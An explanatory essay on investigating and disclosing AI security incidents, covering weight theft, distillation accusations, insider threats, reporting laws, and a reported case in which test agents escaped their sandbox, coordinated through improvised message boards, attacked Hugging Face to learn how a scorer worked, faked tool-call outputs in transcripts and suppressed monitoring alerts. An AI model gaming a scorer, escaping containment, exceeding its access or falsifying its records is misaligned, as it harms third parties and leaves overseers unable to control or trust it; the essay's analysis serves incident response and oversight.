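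A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one and does not clear the suspected model, because a careful thief may have removed the fingerprints. Early tests found that fingerprints often survive ordinary further training, but in 2025 one research team defeated ten recently published schemes without much harm to the models' usefulness.

The developer should deposit the secret prompts with a neutral third party before any theft. Otherwise the accused company can object that the developer searched for coincidences afterwards. At the same one-in-1,000 rate, a developer that tried 10,000 prompts would expect about ten matches with an unrelated model by chance.

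A developer can watermark model weights by hiding a pattern in them, with a different pattern in each outside holder's copy. Mistral's chief executive said that the model leaked in 2024 was watermarked, which probably helped the company trace it to a customer. A watermark can identify the customer, but investigators need the customer's own logs to identify the employee who took the file.

### Distillation is a different case

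Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor who secretly distils a developer's model gets an imitation that may be worse than the original, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original. Distillation leaves traces in customer records but none in the weight store. The team that investigates misuse should handle suspected distillation.

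Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, or 11 a day if spread over two months, and an ordinary programmer could easily send more. The case therefore depends on linking the accounts to one another.

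According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, request details and signs of shared infrastructure. The traffic also focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence expressed high confidence in the finding but could not say precisely how much the three labs' models had improved.

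This is reasonable evidence that somebody collected answers in bulk, but weaker evidence of what they did with them, because Anthropic could not see the other companies' training data. Testing the finished models would help. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that training on text with a hidden statistical watermark can leave a detectable trace in the new model, in favourable conditions even if only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. Because a distilled model can pick up such traces from the original's answers, investigators would need to compare the weights, not just the answers, to tell whether a model was distilled or stolen.

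OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a US House committee in February. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on them, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI's letter also described Chinese companies using intermediaries to get round its access restrictions. The article points out that American developers are also accused of training on other people's data without permission. That is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

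In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry.

### When security staff are suspects

A thief with administrator access can also damage the investigation. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his administrator access to copy confidential company data and changed how long the company kept some of its logs. Ubiquiti then put him on the team responding to the breach, and while on that team he sent the company an anonymous ransom demand for about $2 million. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

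An AI developer should assume the thief may be on the response team. A board committee can hire a forensic company that does not already work for the security department, and give it direct access to the central log store. The company should first check everyone who can change logs, issue keys or approve access to weights.

Outside investigators won't know how the systems fit together, and hours matter. They can first clear two or three security engineers by checking their access records, which can be done within a day, and then use those engineers as guides. The rest of the department can continue with containment, with two people approving each change, but should not learn whom the investigators suspect.

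### When the state should lead

Google could see that files had gone to Ding's personal accounts, which were on its cloud service, but the FBI executed a search warrant for the accounts' contents and seized the devices at his home. The police should lead once the company can't reach the evidence, or when the suspect may destroy it or leave the country. Calling them early has little downside. OpenAI went to the FBI about the recorder within days, when the incident could still have been a prank or a private grudge.

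If a foreign state may be responsible, intelligence services may recognise the intruder from other victims' cases. But they may prefer to keep watching the intruder, and they may not be able to tell the company what they learn. The company should take their advice on whom to alert and when, but it should not leave weights exposed, even if they advise it. It could, for example, agree to leave a decoy file in place once it has moved the real checkpoint.

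Police want to catch the thief, so they may never ask why the company was vulnerable. The developer therefore needs its own inquiry, reporting to the board committee. California's SB 53 gives the company a reason to avoid one. Kodama and Chen explain that the safety framework a large developer has to follow must cover how it protects its weights, so a finding that someone stole them could also lead to a finding that the company broke the law.

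### Silence or warning

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It did not tell the FBI either. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

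OpenAI's decision not to tell the public about the breach is defensible, because an announcement might have drawn more hackers and would have given customers nothing to do. Not telling the FBI is much harder to defend, because OpenAI based that decision on a judgement about the hacker's identity that the FBI was better placed to make. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, wrote a memo to the board after the breach arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The breach also didn't stay secret for long, because everyone at the company knew about it.

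Secrecy is most useful while a suspect can still be caught. OpenAI confirmed the discovery of the conference-room recorder on 13 October, after the arrest, and an earlier announcement would probably have helped the suspect. Developers can tell the government on the first day without alerting the suspect, and the law may require them to report stolen weights quickly, since the EU's code of practice sets a deadline of days. They can also share the intruder's network traces in confidence with other developers as soon as investigators have them, because the same intruder may be inside those developers' systems too.

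The public warning is the hardest to time. If the developer announces that a complete copy of a dangerous model has been stolen, criminals will learn there is something to buy. But hospitals, banks and software companies may face attacks that use the model without its safeguards, and the developer knows best what it can do. A developer that has reason to think a complete copy was taken should at least tell government cybersecurity agencies which attacks the model is good at, so that they can warn likely targets without naming the source. Once the copy is in use or on sale, the developer gains little by staying silent and should make the warning public.

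## Writing up findings and telling those outside

Staff who must prevent a repeat and outsiders who need a warning can act only on what the investigators have written down. A company should write one full report, then remove details from it to make shorter versions for victims, authorities and the public. Accounts written separately for each audience tend to become inconsistent, and a court that obtains two of them will ask which one is true.

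### What the report should contain

The report should begin with its limits: which questions the investigators had to answer, which dates they covered, who chose those dates, and what evidence they had and lacked. METR did this well in its report on the July attack. It listed questions it had not tried to answer, such as whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. It also said it didn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

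The report should then give the findings, each with its likelihood and evidence, followed by the causes, including decisions people made. OpenAI covered its training in detail, but in August it was still separately reviewing how staff had handled the early signals, so it did not explain the advice of 27 June.

Investigators who disagree with a finding should be able to attach their own statement. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, added his own observations as an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. A text that all the commissioners had to agree on might have left out this difference.

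The last part is the remedies, where OpenAI's report is weak. Its plan of action has 34 numbered measures, none with a named owner or a completion date. Many appear under the heading "Changes made" although OpenAI describes them as still in development. One of these is tooling "to identify and halt evaluation workloads" across the company. A checkable version might read: "The head of research infrastructure will have a tool by 30 September that stops any evaluation within a minute. Internal audit will test it in October on five running evaluations, without warning."

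### Who decides the remedy, and who checks it

Investigators should say what a remedy has to achieve, but they shouldn't choose it alone. Someone who has argued for years that the company needs more monitoring will find it easy to conclude that poor monitoring was the cause. If the same person then picks the remedy, they will also be reluctant to find that it failed. Investigators also don't have to live with a remedy's drawbacks. Cutting every sandbox off from the web would have made the July escape much harder, but some training tasks need web pages, and somebody has to decide whether to give those tasks up.

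If managers alone chose the remedies, they would tend to choose the cheapest. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) offers a sensible compromise. It can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation has to answer each one in writing within 90 days, and the NTSB keeps a public record of what happened to each recommendation. At an AI developer, managers could answer each of the investigators' recommendations by accepting it, proposing another way to reach the same aim, or refusing with reasons. The board committee would decide whether a refusal stands.

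Internal audit is the natural department to check that the work was done, unless it approved the control that failed. The check has to test whether the remedy achieves its aim, not just whether the repair works. The three requests that OpenAI's rebuilt package service refused on 6 July could have been mistaken for proof that the repair had worked. A better test would be to put capable agents in a sealed copy of the system for several days and see whether they find any way out. The case should stay open until the remedy passes, and the committee should get a list of overdue measures every quarter.

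### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI and METR both published on 26 August, which gives a rare chance to compare a company's account of an incident with an outsider's.

| Question | OpenAI's technical report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Which period? | 20 April to late July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| What did the agents want from Hugging Face? | Solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
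| How did training contribute? | It rewarded probing and improvised communication | Out of scope |
| What were the agents' instructions? | No prompt given | To use only the intended vulnerability, or fail |
| Did agents tamper with their transcripts? | Not in any way that affected the logs its graders or monitors see | Yes, at least 96 transcripts contain faked tool calls |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed the missing prompt. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is a much better source on training and on the months before the attack, including the warnings since May, which METR's report does not mention. But a reader who had only OpenAI's report would get the motive wrong.

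OpenAI's account of the motive was inconsistent. In its summary post of the same day, OpenAI agreed with METR that most agents already had the correct flag and were worried about the scorer, but the technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The disagreement about tampering matters more because the whole reconstruction depends on the transcripts. In one of METR's examples, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI may mean only that no agent edited a log after the fact. That would be true but not very reassuring, since an agent that fakes a command's output before the system records it doesn't need to edit the log. OpenAI commented on METR's draft before publication, so it could have explained the difference. When a company and an outside investigator report on the same event, they should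 publish a joint list of their disagreements.

The two reports also give different figures for impossible tasks. Tasks that no model had ever solved at OpenAI make up 22 per cent of the benchmark. METR cites the benchmark's creators, who estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks (about 270 to 360) can't be solved in the intended way. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's scorer never checked how a task was solved, so models may have passed some of the impossible tasks by another route. If so, more tasks gave agents a reason to cheat than OpenAI's figure suggests.

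### Telling victims

Developers should tell victims before they tell the public, and they need not wait until they can explain what happened. On 20 July, OpenAI warned Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before it knew that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's reply revealed the connection.

A notice to a victim should list the systems and accounts affected, the times, any traces the victim can search for, what the victim should do now, and what the developer doesn't know. It should name a contact and give the date of the next update. The victim may have its own legal deadline. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it, and it may need the developer's records to tell whether one occurred.

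Some victims are easy to overlook. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so those customers were victims too. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would notify the services directly, which leaves each service to tell the account's owner. The owners need to know even if they exposed their own passwords, because the passwords may still work. The developer should ask each service to confirm that it has told the owner.

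### What the law requires

Kodama and Chen set out the California and EU deadlines as they stood in January 2026. New York settled the final version of its rules in March, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Type of incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
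| California, SB 53 | Any of these that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
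| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |
| EU AI Act itself | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Developers that sign the EU's Code use it to show they comply with the Act. They must send further reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's deadline differs markedly from California's. Davis Polk, a law firm, adds that New York's regulator may accept federal reporting rules in place of its own.

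These laws might not have covered the best-known incident of the year. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes safety evaluations.

The last reason is open to argument. Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exclusion, for tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tested hacking. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company. In Europe, the Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. That describes the main model in the attack, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and played a smaller part.

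California's reports also go to the state, not the public, though the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

### A deadline that comes before the facts

Suppose all these deadlines had applied to the July attack and had run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The 24-hour notice would have been due on 21 July, New York's on 23 July, the EU's five-day report on 25 July and California's on 4 August. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed the four accounts on other services. The better explanation of the motive came on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack.

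OpenAI could have met the five-day deadline honestly with something like this:

> **Notice, 25 July.** Agents running on two of our models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face this month. We have stopped the tests and locked the main model away. We think the agents wanted the answers to the test, but we have studied few of their transcripts and may be wrong. We don't yet know whether they used other companies' systems. We will write again by 22 August. **Correction, 28 July.** The agents also used four accounts on four other services. This replaces the fourth sentence of our notice. **Correction, 26 August.** Most of the agents already had the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This replaces the third sentence of our notice. We changed it after outside researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

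California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the date of discovery is hard to settle. If discovery means 5 July, when responders found Artifactory compromised, the deadline would have fallen on 20 July, the day OpenAI learned that Hugging Face was involved. If it means the first sighting of agents on the internet in late May, the deadline would have passed in June. A company can avoid choosing the most convenient date by counting from the earliest related entry in its register of reports.

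### Speed and accuracy

OpenAI's first notice, published on 21 July, is a good test of what a company can safely say after one day. OpenAI said that two or more models had taken part, that they had escaped through an unknown flaw in a package service, and that they had used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Those statements held up, but its view of the models' aims did not, though OpenAI had introduced it with the words "All evidence suggests". Anthropic's first account of its own break-ins also described the events correctly but gave an explanation that did not hold up.

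An early notice should therefore stick to events and label any explanation as a guess. Even then, people may keep repeating a first description after it has been corrected. OpenAI's notice called the main model "pre-release". A week later OpenAI explained that it had never intended to release the model. Yet when Pennsylvania joined other states in demanding answers, its Attorney General's Office stated in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model.

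That risk is still smaller than the harm of leaving other defenders unwarned until late August. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing a claim is a failure only if the company does it silently, because a dated correction records what the company knew at the time and why it changed its mind.

OpenAI dated its updates and put them above the original text, which is good practice. But the 26 August update only links to the new findings, and the old sentence about test solutions remains below it. A correction should identify the sentence it replaces, so that readers who arrive from a search engine don't rely on the July version.

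### Reasons to say less

The strongest pressure to disclose less comes from lawsuits. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, using the company's own publications as evidence. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October admission that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had written in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Few defence lawyers would want a client to publish that sentence, but it is one of the most useful in the report.

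Xinhua's account of the complaint also shows why silence is dangerous. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. There may be an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have found the others later, for example, or judged them too minor to describe.

California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost $400,000. California courts have also counted violations by the number of people a company misled, and a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The state is also asking for court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. On these figures, the costly accusation is that OpenAI misled people about its safety, and that accusation would have been weaker if OpenAI had published more incidents.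 OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Politicians add to the pressure, as when Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September. A single senator can only ask for documents, but a committee can subpoena them and question executives in public, so a company may worry that the most candid parts of its report will be read aloud at a hearing. Its best protection is to base what it tells Congress, the courts and the public on the same report.

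Trade secrets are a better reason to remove details than to withhold findings. Each removed detail should be replaced with a label that shows what kind of thing is missing. For example, OpenAI partly redacted the name that the agent organising much of the July work gave itself. METR's report prints the name as "PHASEONE[big]", so readers can still follow what that agent did. OpenAI's report calls one affected company "Organization 1" throughout.

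Publishing a vulnerability before the supplier has fixed it helps attackers. On 21 July OpenAI described the flawed package service only as third-party software, and on 28 July it named Artifactory. A short delay like that seems reasonable, although other companies that used Artifactory could not check their own copies in the meantime. Published details could also help AI agents avoid detection. In July some of the agents read the benchmark's paper and code online to work out how the scorer might catch them. A detailed public description of a developer's monitors could help a later model in the same way, so developers should share that material only with authorities and outside reviewers.

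### Reasons to say more

Other developers have the same problems. METR notes that agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. A developer that reads about a rival's incident can search its own records within days, as Anthropic did.

KQED could find only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures by late July, and it pointed out that the others may have had failures too. Companies that disclose are at a disadvantage, because the public knows more about their failures than about anyone else's. A legal duty to publish would remove that disadvantage, so developers that already disclose have good reason to support one.

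To keep public trust, a company that describes 27 incidents should also say how many it has recorded altogether, how it defines an incident and why it left the others out. If the larger number first appears in a lawsuit, readers will suspect that the company chose the 27 to look good, even if it didn't.

### Sharing in confidence

Some information is too sensitive to publish but useful enough to share privately with other developers. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement already gives Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI a confidential channel for this. It covers threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, including signs of model autonomy. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements, but gives no examples in its account.

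The Forum argues that near misses belong in such channels more than in mandatory reports. If a law requires companies to report every odd event, officials may miss the serious ones. Companies will also share less with each other if sharing might trigger a legal duty to report or lead to a penalty. This argument is persuasive for early warnings. In late May, OpenAI could have sent the other members two sentences: "Agents without internet access are leaving each other notes in our package cache. Check yours." That would have revealed no trade secret and admitted very little.

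Outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's members share what they should. xAI and the Chinese developers are not on its list of members, and a company that fears embarrassment in front of its rivals can say nothing. A government agency is a useful second recipient because it can warn a hospital or power company that no developer would think to call. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the July attack.

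Confidential sharing should also have an end date. A developer could promise to publish, within six months, at least a count and short description of anything it shares privately, unless the board committee agrees in writing to keep it secret for longer. Six months is long enough to fix most software flaws. The deadline also gives the developer less reason to use private sharing as a substitute for telling the public.
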